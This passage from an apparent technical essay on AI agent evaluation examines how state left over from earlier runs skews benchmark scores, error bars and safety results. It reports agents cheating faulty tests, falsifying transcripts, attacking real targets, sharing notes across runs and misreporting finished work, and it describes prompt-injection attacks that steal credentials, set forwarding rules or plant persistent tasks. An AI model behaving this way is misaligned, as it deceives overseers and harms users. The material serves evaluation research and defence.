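If the evaluator hosts the service, it can start a separate instance for each run. If each OpenAI agent had had its own package service, it could not have used that service to reach the others. Separate instances are the strongest option where practical, because they isolate runs that overlap as well as runs in sequence. Tens of thousands of package services would be expensive, but they need not each store their own copy of the same packages. The runs could read from a shared collection that none of them can change, and keep anything new in a private cache.

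Separate instances can still share infrastructure, such as a database or the machine that fetches packages from outside. An evaluator might also separate one service and overlook another. METR found that the agents had used several less important message boards besides the main one, so if an evaluator blocks only the best-known channel, agents may switch to others.

Evaluators cannot give each run its own copy of GitHub. They can host similar software and load it with some projects, as WebArena does for its code-hosting site, but this substitute lacks the strangers who answer questions or reject bad code on GitHub. This is fine for many test cases, but a serious limitation for those about dealing with such people.

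A recording is simpler than a working copy. The evaluator visits the necessary pages once and saves the responses, and the harness plays them back to every run. All agents see the same pages, and nothing they do alters the recording. (WebArena-Verified's recordings are for grading, not for playback to agents.)

Recordings work best when the evaluator can predict what the agent will request. An agent that phrases its search differently from the person who made the recording gets no saved result. The harness can then return an error, which may fail a good agent for an unusual query, or fetch the page from the live site, which lets runs affect each other again. If it adds the new page to a recording that later runs use, the recording carries state from one run to the next. Evaluators can avoid this by collecting missing pages during a trial period and then freezing the recording, although agents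 that make new kinds of requests will still find pages missing.

A simulated service can answer requests that nobody recorded. It can also accept an agent's changes, show them to that agent, and discard them when the run ends. But it may behave differently from the real service. In the AISI case, a real maintainer examined the suspicious code and rejected it. The designer of a simulated maintainer would have to decide in advance how careful the maintainer is, and that decision could determine whether the agent succeeds. If a language model plays the maintainer, two agents that send the same message in separate runs may get different replies. This variation adds noise, but it is not carryover as long as the model starts afresh each run.

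Agents may also behave differently if they think the people they deal with are not real. AISI could not determine when its agents understood that their actions were real, and called the evidence so far mixed. Moving a test from the live internet to a simulation could therefore change how an agent behaves, or it could make no difference because the agent already assumed it was in a simulation.

### Holding back changes and undoing them

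A gateway between the container and the internet can let the agent read live pages while stopping it from changing them. When the agent submits a post, the gateway keeps it and returns a confirmation, so the post never reaches other runs. The grader can read what the agent tried to send, which is often enough to decide whether the agent completed the task.

When the agent reloads the page to check its work, it finds that the post is missing and tries again, or concludes that the site is broken. To prevent this, the gateway has to store each run's changes and add them to the pages it later returns during that run. This is manageable for a forum post, but for an online order the gateway would have to generate a stock level, a delivery date and perhaps an email from the seller, which means the evaluator would be building a simulation after all.

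The gateway must also identify which requests would change something. Holding back every unfamiliar request is safer, but it blocks some harmless reads and so makes some test cases harder. A person can review uncertain requests, but the agent has to wait. Monitoring alone doesn't keep runs separate, because if the alarm comes after a post has gone out, the evaluator learns about the post sooner but the next agent can still read it.

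When a change has already reached a live service, the evaluator can try to cancel it with a second, compensating action, such as deleting the post, closing the account or returning the order. Removing the agents' leftovers from GitHub was a compensating action, and it required the company's help.

Compensation, which means undoing a run's changes afterwards, restores only what the service allows. A deleted account's name may stay unavailable, and copies of a deleted post may remain in a search engine or someone's inbox. If another run read the post before it was deleted, the deletion does not make that run independent. If two runs changed the same record, undoing the first change may also wipe out the second.

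The evaluator also needs a complete list of what to undo. Given METR's finding about falsified transcripts, it is unwise to rely on the agent's transcript alone. A log that the harness keeps outside the container, where the agent can't edit it, is a better starting point. The service may also apply a deletion late, as Casheekar and Tangirala's service did with writes, so the harness should confirm that the post is gone before it starts another run.

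If evaluators discover a connection between runs only after the test, they can discard the affected runs and repeat them, provided anything the earlier runs left behind is gone. They can also keep the runs and count each connected group as one observation. Both options require identifying the affected runs. In the AISI test, that would mean working out which agents had read the public messages, including any that did nothing visible as a result.

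### AISI's reasons for allowing internet access

AISI wanted to measure the most that the models could do. It had connected its agents to the internet to make the test more realistic, since a capable human attacker can look things up and download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. The institute says such choices were common in evaluations of advanced models and that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

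The programmer and writer Simon Willison was surprised by the open network. With the network open and the classifiers off, Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents began attacking real targets. His criticism of the internet connection is fair, although it is easier to make afterwards and AISI did isolate the test machines from its other systems. The agents needed to download tools, but according to OpenAI, AISI considered the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol unnecessary for the task. A network that allowed the downloads and blocked most other traffic would probably have kept much of the realism AISI wanted.

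Access to other runs' leftovers may even have made the test less realistic. A lone attacker on the real internet would not normally find accounts and offers of help left by other agents working on the same simulated network. An attacker with many agents might well let them share their work, but working together is a different capability, and evaluators who want to measure it should set up the sharing deliberately.

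After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It promised to give its cyber ranges the finer network controls it already used in all its other evaluations, monitor evaluations while they ran, and reconsider how it designed them. It also now requires a positive reason for granting internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made the promised changes by 1 October 2026 and could resume most of the paused work.

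AISI describes these as security measures, and they may not always keep runs separate. A network rule can protect the public and still let agents in different runs leave notes for each other on a permitted service. To keep runs separate as well, an evaluator would have to check the permitted services for anything that one run can write and another can read.

Some questions require the live internet, such as whether an agent can find current information or cope with a site that has recently changed. An evaluator can limit contamination by running most cases against copies or recordings and a smaller set live, one run at a time, checking before each live run for anything earlier runs left behind. If the same agent scores about the same in both settings, the copies and recordings probably leave out little that matters. If it does much better live, the evaluator must determine whether the agent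 used the wider internet well or found something left by an earlier run.

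## How leftover state changes scores and error bars

State left over from an earlier run lowers the score if it makes the next case impossible or misleads the agent. It usually raises the score if it solves the case in advance or gives the agent useful hints.

A case becomes impossible when an earlier agent has removed something the case needs. If one run deletes order 3 from the example shop, no later agent can refund it. The best and worst agents both fail, so the case no longer helps distinguish them.

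If an earlier agent's bug fix is still in the code, the hidden tests (the grader's tests, which the agent never sees) pass before the next agent starts, so an agent that does nothing gets full credit. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) deliberately applied the correct fix to 200 cases from SWE-bench Verified before giving them to agents. Depending on the model and its software, the agents made unnecessary changes to the working code in 35 to 65% of cases. Such a change may not break anything, but if it does, the agent could fail a case it would have passed by doing nothing.

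Hints can come from an earlier attempt at the same case, like the git history that Claude read in Anthropic's internal tests, or from a different but related case. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems. Each agent worked through a series once in a continuing session that kept all its files, and once with a new session and a clean workspace for every problem. A quarter of the way through the time limit, which was usually 30 minutes, the continuing agents' best solutions were ahead by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. So the same leftovers could raise scores a lot on a benchmark with a tight time limit and hardly at all on one with a generous limit. The continuing agents also kept their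 whole conversation, which is more than a test machine that wasn't cleaned would normally pass on.

To test the effect of misleading work, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a wrong or incomplete fix from a weaker model to the code in 150 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.7% of them, compared with 27.3% when it started from the original code. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5.3%, compared with 24.4%. Sonnet left the broken code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. In the 200-case test, they had left correct fixes unchanged less often, at 65.0% and 60.5% respectively. The models seem to have had little ability to tell a good fix from a bad one.

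### Starting from another agent's failed attempt

*SWE-Residual* studies misleading work in more detail. It ran three open-weight models, from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families, on clean copies of cases from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. Each run could last up to eight hours. The study kept a run's final state only if the model had declared the work complete, the hidden tests still failed, and the model had changed more than caches, logs and build outputs. It excluded duplicates and runs ended by infrastructure failures.

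Two people then independently checked that the earlier work in each candidate was a coherent attempt at the request and that the hidden tests matched the request. Some runs had hundreds of steps, so the reviewers worked from the request, the changes and a summary of the run written by GLM-5.3, one of the three models that had produced the attempts.

The builders reconstructed each of the 207 candidates that remained after the review from a clean start. For DeepSWE, they applied the saved changes to the original code without committing them, so the git history stayed clean. For Terminal-Bench, they replayed the recorded commands and saved the resulting machine with its programs still running. Three reconstructions failed, three produced unusable environments, and three gave no valid test result or no longer failed the tests. That left 198 states, 165 from 90 DeepSWE cases and 33 from 21 Terminal-Bench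 cases.

Many of these states look almost finished. The median DeepSWE state passes 98.4% of the hidden tests. This figure overstates the progress because some tests check existing features and passed before any work began.

Five other models then attempted the same cases from a clean start and from the leftover states. The request, hidden tests, agent software, prompt and budget were identical, and nobody told the agent about the earlier attempt. Every run had its own copy of the starting state, so the runs did not contaminate one another. Where a case had two or three leftover states, the researchers first averaged the results from those states so that each case had equal weight.

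| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, leftover | Drop in points | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, leftover | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 | 47.6% | 14.3% | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 | 38.1% | 14.3% | 23.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 | 71.4% | 36.5% | 34.9 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 | 42.9% | 20.6% | 22.2 |
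| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 20.6 |

Every agent did much worse when it started from leftover states, losing 20.6 to 53.5 points on DeepSWE and 20.6 to 34.9 on Terminal-Bench (calculated from unrounded scores). Scores dropped with leftovers from each of the three earlier models, so the drop does not depend on how one particular model fails.

On DeepSWE the ranking changed as well. Qwen-3.8-Flash was last from a clean start and second from the leftover states. GLM-5.3-Flash went from 17.8 points ahead of it to 15.2 points behind. To judge whether this could be luck, an evaluator needs the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured score typically falls from its long-run average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n) for a pass-or-fail score s on n independent cases. By this formula, the two gaps between GLM and Qwen are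 each about two and a half standard errors, so the reversal is unlikely to be luck. Gemini's 3.3-point lead over GLM from a clean start could easily be luck. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-6-Sol came first and Qwen last in both conditions, but there were only 21 cases, so each is worth almost 5 points.

### Why the agents failed

The researchers call the main cause *acceptance bias*, in which the agent uses the inherited work to decide what is left to do, without checking that work against the request. On DeepSWE, where they could compare individual tests, 58.9 to 88.2% of an agent's failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. From a clean start, the agents passed 72.8 to 88.4% of those tests.

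In every leftover run, the agents inspected the inherited changes, and they never discarded them and started again, although they could have. In failed runs, they kept between 86.4 and 98.6% of the lines that the earlier model had written. Where the reference solution changes a file that the earlier model had left alone, agents changed such a file in 40.5 to 47.9% of their clean runs but only 6.7 to 15.0% of their leftover runs, in which they often opened these files without changing them.

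One case asks for an encryption package. The leftover state failed 11 hidden tests, all of which Gemini-3.8-Flash had passed from a clean start. Starting from the leftover state, the model inspected the changes and ran the package's own tests, which passed. It then submitted without editing any files and reported that it had implemented the package.

In 11 of 30 sampled failures, GPT-6-Sol identified the fault in the inherited work and tried to repair it, while Gemini, Qwen and GLM each did so in at most two of 30. GPT-6-Sol still lost 32 points on DeepSWE.

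When Gemini, Qwen and GLM retried cases they had solved from a clean start, this time from the leftover states, they failed 61.9 to 81.3% of the time. The drops in the table are a better measure of the harm because they compare all the cases in both conditions. These failure rates are higher, but agents vary between attempts, so some of these runs would presumably have failed on a second clean start too.

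### What these drops say about accidental contamination

*SWE-Residual* deliberately uses leftovers from failed attempts at the same case, and its builders chose attempts that looked complete. Accidental contamination usually comes from a different case and may be an unrelated file that the next agent never opens. The drops of 20 to 50 points therefore show how much a leftover can lower scores, but they are not an estimate of the effect of a faulty reset on an ordinary benchmark.

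These results do not estimate how failing to reset between repeated attempts at one case affects scores, because the builders excluded successful attempts. Suppose an agent passes a case 70% of the time from a clean start and 20% of the time from its own failed work. Without a reset, its second attempt starts from a working solution 70% of the time and from failed work the other 30%. If the agent leaves every working solution intact, the second attempt passes 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 76% of the time. That is 6 points higher than from a clean start, even though starting from failed work lowers the agent's pass rate by 50 points. The second attempt's pass rate would fall below 70% only if the agent broke more than about 9% of the working solutions it inherited.

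Scores dropped similarly on an earlier benchmark with older models. For *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta, which builds long-running agents, collected failed Terminal-Bench attempts by GPT-4o mini and had other models take over. The average score was 26.3% on the original benchmark and 11.2% on the recovery version. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on the original with 34.8% and third on the recovery version, while GPT-5 scored 20.2% on the original and came first on recovery. The accompanying workshop paper, *Recovery-Bench*, suggests that recovering from earlier mistakes is a distinct ability, and the reversal in *SWE-Residual* supports this.

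The size of Letta's drop is harder to interpret because some of it may come from the choice of cases. The cases that GPT-4o mini failed are probably harder than Terminal-Bench as a whole, and the 26.3% appears to cover the whole benchmark. *SWE-Residual* avoids this problem by using the same cases in both conditions. In Letta's test, the changed environment alone lowered scores significantly. Adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered them further, and adding the full record of those actions produced the lowest scores. The environment-only version is the closest to ordinary contamination, since a harness doesn't normally give an agent another run's transcript.

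For accidental effects between different cases, the most relevant figure is AgentLab's estimate that ignoring WebArena's task order might reduce performance by 1–2%. A small effect is plausible, because many WebArena cases only read pages and most pairs of cases probably use different records. But an effect that small is hard to measure. At a score of 50%, the standard error on 812 cases is about 1.8 points. The difference between two such passes has a standard error of about 2.5 points if they are independent, so one pass with the task order and one without would not reliably reveal a loss of 1 or 2 points. (Comparing the passes case by case would help somewhat.)

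A small change in the average score can also result from larger errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent would pass half of 100 cases from a clean start, but leftover state makes nine cases impossible and solves eight others in advance. On average, the agent loses 4.5 passes and gains 4, so its score barely changes even though 17 cases no longer test it. An equally capable agent that makes the same nine cases impossible but leaves no finished solutions would lose 4.5 points.

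### Repeated runs and pass^k

Carryover also affects measures of an agent's consistency. A customer-service agent that handles a refund correctly three times out of four is not very useful, so *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k independent runs of a case succeed, averaged over cases. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

If an agent passes a case 75% of the time, two independent runs both pass with probability 0.75², or 56%. If the second run instead finds the first run's work and always copies its result, both pass 75% of the time. Each run still has a 75% chance of passing, so the average score doesn't show the copying. The difference is larger with three runs, which all pass 42% of the time if they are independent, according to Anthropic's guide, but 75% of the time if they share one result.

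Most connections are weaker than copying. For two runs that each pass with probability p, the chance that both pass is

p² + r·p(1 − p),

where r is the correlation between their results. It is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if the second copies the first. With p = 0.75 and r = 0.3, both runs pass 62% of the time.

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With k = 2, six successes in eight runs give 15 successful pairs out of 28, or 54%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this estimate assumes exchangeable runs, which requires that earlier attempts not change the external state for later ones.

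The estimate uses only the two totals, so it doesn't reflect which runs were connected. Suppose that in a set of eight runs, every second run copied the one before it. Of the 28 possible pairs, four consist of a run and its copy, and both pass with probability 0.75. In the other 24, the probability is 0.5625. The estimate will average 58.9%, which is too high for independent runs and too low for copied ones. It will also vary more from one test to the next, because the eight runs contain only four separate attempts. As Casheekar and Tangirala point out, evaluators can still compute pass^k when one run changes the next, but it no longer measures the chance that k independent runs all succeed.

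*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves a more general result. If k runs share a hidden condition but are otherwise independent, the chance that all of them succeed is at least pᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the average pass rate. Suppose an agent passes 95% of the time on a clean server and 55% of the time on one with a stale cache. If half of all pairs of runs share a clean server and the other half share a stale one, the average pass rate is 75%. Both runs in a pair pass 60% of the time, compared with 56% if the runs were independent, and at least one passes 90% of the time, compared with 94%. Sharing a server therefore makes the agent look more consistent than it is and makes retrying look less useful.

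The paper suggests using the gap between the observed pass^k and pᵏ as a warning of hidden connections between runs. This can help, but a mixture of easy and hard cases also produces a large gap, so the gap doesn't establish that state leaked. The estimate based on totals also can't reveal connections between runs of a single case, for the reason given in the eight-run example. A more direct check is to compare, for one case, how often two runs both pass when they shared a server and when they did not.

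The result also doesn't cover runs that directly change one another's conditions, where carryover can make an agent look less consistent as well as more. Suppose a case requires the agent to redeem a coupon that works only once. A perfect agent passes the first run and fails the second, so it averages 50% over the two runs but has no chance of passing both. If the runs were independent with the same 50% pass rate, that chance would be 25%.

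### How many independent runs the results are worth

Connected runs also make the usual error bars too narrow. Suppose an evaluator divides n runs into groups of m, each group shares one test server, and any two runs in a group have correlation r. If a single result has variance v, the results in one group add up to a total with variance mv + m(m − 1)rv. The first term is the variance that m independent runs would have, and the second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs within the group. Dividing the whole expression by mv gives the variance inflation:

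1 + (m − 1)r.

With 400 independent runs and a score of 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points. If the runs come in groups of 10 with a within-group correlation of r = 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large. The 400 runs then contain as much information as about 400/3.7 ≈ 108 independent runs. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, to 4.8 points, and the 95% interval widens from about 45–55% to 41–59%. A 6-point lead over a fixed target would look convincing with the first interval but not the second.

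Group size matters as well as correlation. With the same r of 0.3, 400 runs in groups of two are worth about 308 independent runs. If all 400 share one server, they are worth about three. A single group can never be worth more than 1/r independent runs, however many runs it contains. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a severe case in a different setting. When language models judged the same answer ten times, the ten judgements were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt.

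Repeated runs of a hard task tend to fail together even on clean machines. This raises the correlation between runs, so correlation alone does not show contamination. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) divides the variation in agents' results into differences between tasks and inconsistency on the same task, and uses the intraclass correlation to measure the share that comes from differences between tasks. To measure the effect of leftover state, an evaluator has to compare runs of the same task that shared an environment with runs that didn't.

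Carryover also makes repeated attempts less useful. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the variance due to the choice of cases from the variance due to differences between an agent's attempts at the same case. They assume that attempts are independent given each case's success rate, so ten attempts per case reduce the second variance to a tenth. If leftover state gives the attempts a correlation of 0.3, the variance inflation formula implies that ten attempts reduce it only to 37%, and that no number of attempts would reduce it below 30%.

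An evaluator rarely knows r, and it may differ between pairs, for instance if a run affects the next run more than it affects the tenth run after it. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the correlations from the data. The method takes the ordinary variance of the average score and, for every pair of results in the same group, adds the product of their deviations from the average, divided by n². If results in a group tend to be high or low together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the method to question-and-answer benchmarks with related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

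The same calculation works for runs that share a server if there are many groups and they are independent of one another. It fails if all cases share one copy of each site, as in an ordinary pass through WebArena. There is then only one group, the deviations from its average cancel out, and the formula gives a standard error close to zero. The evaluator would instead have to repeat the whole pass several times on restored sites and treat each pass as one observation.

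### Interference and bias

In causal inference, *interference* occurs when the treatment given to one unit changes the outcome of another. For example, if your neighbours are vaccinated, you are less likely to be infected, whether or not you are vaccinated yourself. Without interference, the outcome of unit i is Yᵢ(aᵢ), which depends only on aᵢ, the treatment that unit receives. With interference, it is Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ), which may depend on every unit's treatment. In an agent benchmark, the units are runs, and the treatment is the agent that the evaluator assigns to each run.

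Interference can spoil a comparison even if both agents attempt every case. Suppose a careful agent would score 60% from clean starts and a careless one 50%. The evaluator alternates them on a shared site, where the careless agent deletes records that later runs need. The careless agent's own score doesn't change, because it always runs after an agent that does no damage. If the deletions lower the careful agent's score by 10 points, the two tie at 50%. Miller recommends comparing agents case by case because this usually reduces noise, but it doesn't help here because the two agents start the same case from different states.

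When leftover state connects runs, evaluators can model the connection or count each connected group as one observation. Both methods can give more accurate error bars, but neither by itself changes the average, which may be wrong. In Casheekar and Tangirala's replay experiment, for example, grouping the connected runs left run B's success rate at 25%, although B always passed when the runs had separate namespaces.

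More data can make the error bars more misleading, because they narrow around a biased score. Suppose an agent's true score from clean starts is 50%, but carryover makes one case in ten impossible, regardless of how hard the case was. The expected score is then 45%. With the 400 grouped runs from the earlier example, the 95% interval is about 36 to 54%, which is wide enough to include the true score. With 40,000 runs in groups of the same size, the interval shrinks to 44.1 to 45.9% and excludes the true score.

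If the evaluator wants to know how well an agent handles ten consecutive requests in a shop that nobody resets, a group of ten runs on one shop can measure that without bias. To learn how the agent performs from a clean start, the evaluator needs some clean runs. Rerunning a random sample of the cases on fresh copies of the shop and comparing the results with the original results would estimate the size and direction of the bias. If the sample is small, the estimate may be too uncertain to correct the score.

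## How contamination distorts safety results

Safety tests measure whether an agent will cause harm. Many of them use *prompt injection*, in which the evaluator hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and then gives the agent an ordinary task. The *attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the harmful action, so a lower rate is better. Leftover state can make a case impossible to complete, which lowers the agent's score on a capability benchmark but makes the agent look safe on a safety benchmark, because the attack can't succeed.

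Safety cases are also more likely than ordinary ones to leave changes behind in the environment. The harness puts hostile text there, and if the cleanup misses it, the next agent may read it. Many attacks also ask the agent to change or destroy something. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 120 attacks on personal assistants, tests for altered configuration files, forwarded credentials and destructive actions, among other harms. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks designed specifically to have lasting effects, which try to make the agent poison its own memory, install a permanent backdoor or break the mechanism for undoing its changes.

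Graders often judge harm by the state at the end of a run. The grading scripts in *SkillSafetyBench* check for evidence such as leaked content in a finished document or a poisoned record in the agent's memory. This is more reliable than asking the agent whether it misbehaved. But when a grader checks only the final state, the evidence it finds may come from an earlier run.

### False reassurance and false alarm

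The next two examples are invented, and each has 20 cases.

In the first, an agent handles email on a machine that holds a file of credentials. Each of the 20 cases includes an email with a hidden instruction to send that file to an outside address, and the grader checks whether the file arrived. The agent always obeys, so its attack success rate would be 100% if every case started from a clean state. In case 1, the instruction also tells the agent to delete the file afterwards to hide the theft. The agent does both, and the grader correctly records a successful attack. The harness then clears the inbox but doesn't restore the file. In case 2, the agent looks for the file and reports that it's missing. The other 18 attacks fail in the same way, so the measured attack success rate is 5%.

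In the second example, each case orders the agent to create a rule that forwards all mail to the attacker. The agent obeys in case 1 and refuses in the other 19, so its true compliance rate is 5%. The grader checks whether the forwarding rule exists at the end of each case. Nobody removes the rule after case 1, so the grader finds it in all 20 cases and the measured rate is 100%.

The size of both errors depends on when the damaging case runs.

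| Example | Rate from clean starts | Damaging case runs 1st | Runs 10th | Runs 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials file, agent always obeys | 100% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Forwarding rule, agent obeys once | 5% | 100% | 55% | 5% |

If the harness shuffled the cases many times without resetting anything, an agent that obeys every attacker and one that refuses 19 times in 20 would both average 52.5%, so shuffling would hide the difference between them.

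The second error is easier to fix. Comparing the mail settings before and after each run would remove the 19 failures wrongly attributed to the agent. But if the agent obeyed again in case 7 and the mail program ignored the duplicate rule, the settings wouldn't change and the comparison would miss that failure. A record of the agent's actions catches it, because the record shows the attempt to create the rule in case 7 and no such attempt in the cases where the agent refused.

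*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded AgentDojo runs from such records by matching each action against the attacker's stated goal. In one test, GPT-4o mini had no tool for sending email, and AgentDojo's own check put the attack success rate at zero. But the action record showed that in one run the agent had leaked the information by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. AgentDojo's check missed this because it tested only for an email. Leftover state didn't cause that mistake, but the same method would help with the forwarding rule. The method requires an attack with a recognisable target, and Owiredu-Ashley left out one attack because its recipients varied.

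An action record helps less when the credentials file is missing, since the agent may give up before it tries to send anything. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that work through stored state, records how far each attack got. Its scale runs from no contact with the hostile content, through accepting it and attempting the harmful action, to confirmed harm. An agent that tried to send the missing file might reach the attempt stage, which would distinguish it from an agent that refused early. But an agent that only searched for the file would probably score as safer than it is.

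### Hostile text in a harmless control

Evaluators usually run some cases without an attack, as controls, to measure how often the agent misbehaves unprompted and whether it can still do its normal work. If a hostile email from an attack case stays in the inbox, the next control is actually an attack case mislabeled as a control.

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 30% of attack cases and 2% of uncontaminated controls, so the attack adds 28 percentage points. If the hostile email remains in half the controls, their rate rises to 16%, and the attack seems to add only 14 points. The evaluator would conclude that the agent often does harm without being attacked and that attacks make only a moderate difference. Contamination causes a different error if the agent notices the leftover email and stops to warn the user, because the agent then seems to be refusing a harmless task.

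Starting a new chat doesn't clear contamination stored outside the conversation. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that keep a memory file and a list of scheduled tasks between conversations. They injected an instruction once and then started five fresh sessions on the same workspace. In 30 scheduled-task cases, Qwen3-235B wrote the instruction to its task list 93.3% of the time. It acted on the instruction in 76.7% of the 30 cases in the first fresh session and in 70.0% in the fifth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the instruction to its task list in 10% of cases and acted on it in all of those cases in every fresh session.

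The instructions hardly faded because the file stayed the same and each new session reread it. A harness that replaces the conversation but keeps the workspace would reproduce these conditions by accident. The figures for the memory file are less useful for predicting the result of a control, since Xu and colleagues always followed up with a request on the same topic as the planted note. A control on another topic might never trigger the note. Scheduled tasks don't need a matching request, so they could run during any later case.

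In one *HarnessSafe* experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the hostile source with a harmless version in 279 cases as a control. The measured attack success rate was still 0.4%, or one case. They traced it to a marker on the machine that the grader counts as evidence of harm, not to any spread of hostile content. Without the control, this false alarm would have been hard to notice.

### Damage blamed on the wrong model

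If two agents take turns on one machine, the second can be blamed for what the first did. For example, a background program that the first agent started may send out stolen data an hour later, while the second agent is running. The theft would then appear in the network traffic log during the second agent's run.

Responsibility is less clear when the second agent carries out an instruction that the first one stored. The second agent acted on the instruction but never had the chance to reject the email it came from. In the scheduled-task tests by Xu and colleagues, the models differed far more in how often they stored the instruction than in how often they later followed it. The share of cases in which they stored it ranged from 3.3% for GPT-5.4 to 93.3% for Qwen3-235B. Once it was stored, all five models usually followed it.

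An evaluator who tested Qwen first and then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same workspaces could get a misleading result. If Sonnet followed the entries Qwen had written as reliably as it followed its own, its attack success rate would be about 93% instead of 10%. Nobody has run that test, and the evidence that Sonnet follows its own entries comes from only three cases. Sonnet might be more suspicious of entries it didn't write, although it would have no obvious way to recognise them in a new session.

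*HarnessSafe* reduces this risk by giving every run a unique marker. An attack gets the highest level of confirmation only if its run's marker reaches a trap server that the evaluator controls, during the stage in which the harm should occur. A late message from another run would carry the wrong marker. The marker can't confirm every attack this way, because some harm never leaves the machine. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI, 13 attacks succeeded, but only five reached the highest level. For the other eight, the evaluation relied on other evidence, such as changes to files, which the harness also has to link to the right run.

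### Dangerous capabilities

Some safety tests measure whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into a company network. Work left over from earlier runs affects these scores much as it affects other capability scores, but here a falsely high score may lead a developer to restrict a model that is less dangerous than it looks.

Suppose an attack on a simulated network has five steps, and a model has an even chance of completing each one. From a clean start, it completes all five about 3% of the time. If an earlier run left stolen passwords that make the first three steps unnecessary, its success rate rises to 25%, even though the model is no more skilled and the grader correctly records that it reached the end. Leftover changes can also give false reassurance, because even a highly capable model scores zero if an earlier run crashed the server it has to attack.

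Agents use finished work when they find it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with another lab's access token in July 2026. Removing every copy can be hard. *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on a mixture of tasks, removed parts of the git history, build files, installed copies of the software and duplicate source folders to stop models taking solutions that came with their programming environments. An evaluator who wants to erase a successful break-in may similarly have to search through passwords, accounts and open connections.

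### Misbehaviour prompted by other agents' traces

Traces of earlier work can also change what an agent is willing to do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it broke the rule against special code to make the faulty test pass.

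Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's code, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of agents who had seen only honest work. The shared code came from live teammates working through the same problem in rounds, not from a finished test, so the 94% figure doesn't estimate how often agents would cheat after a failed reset.

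The jump from 7% to 94% also overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The team instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and that statement by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. A later experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record still found very large effects. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in the first experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

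Some of the other conditions are closer to contamination. When Vaid showed solitary agents a working cheat without saying who wrote it or whether anyone had accepted it, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 who saw no cheat. In another experiment, fresh agents received only an earlier agent's notes. They cheated 39% of the time when the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% when it had seen an empty record, a difference that could be due to chance. A stray file might therefore encourage some cheating, but probably much less than an approved example from a teammate.

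The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. Leftovers of this kind would make GPT-4.1 look much worse without changing Opus's results, exaggerating a real difference between them. Leftovers could also make an agent look better. In a team chat, an honest agent's warning about the faulty test reduced the number of cheats from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. If such a warning remained in a later case, the next agent might behave well because another agent had told it to.

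### How safety benchmarks separate their cases

*CLAWSAFETY* starts a fresh cloud machine from a saved image for each case. The harness unpacks the scenario's files, adds hostile content through one channel and gives the agent its task. The harness also intercepts and logs the agent's attempts to affect anything outside the machine. If the agent deletes a credentials file or adds a forwarding rule, that change disappears with the machine, and an email to the attacker does not affect other runs. Different runs may share the outside server that hosts the hostile web pages, but the agents only need to read from it.

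Wei and colleagues ran each case three times for each combination of model and agent software and reported the majority result. Using a majority makes it more important that each run starts clean. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time and the runs are independent, at least two of three succeed 21.6% of the time. If damage left by the first run determines the results of the second and third, those runs add no information. The apparent rate is then 30%, and the majority is wrong whenever the first run isn't representative of the agent.

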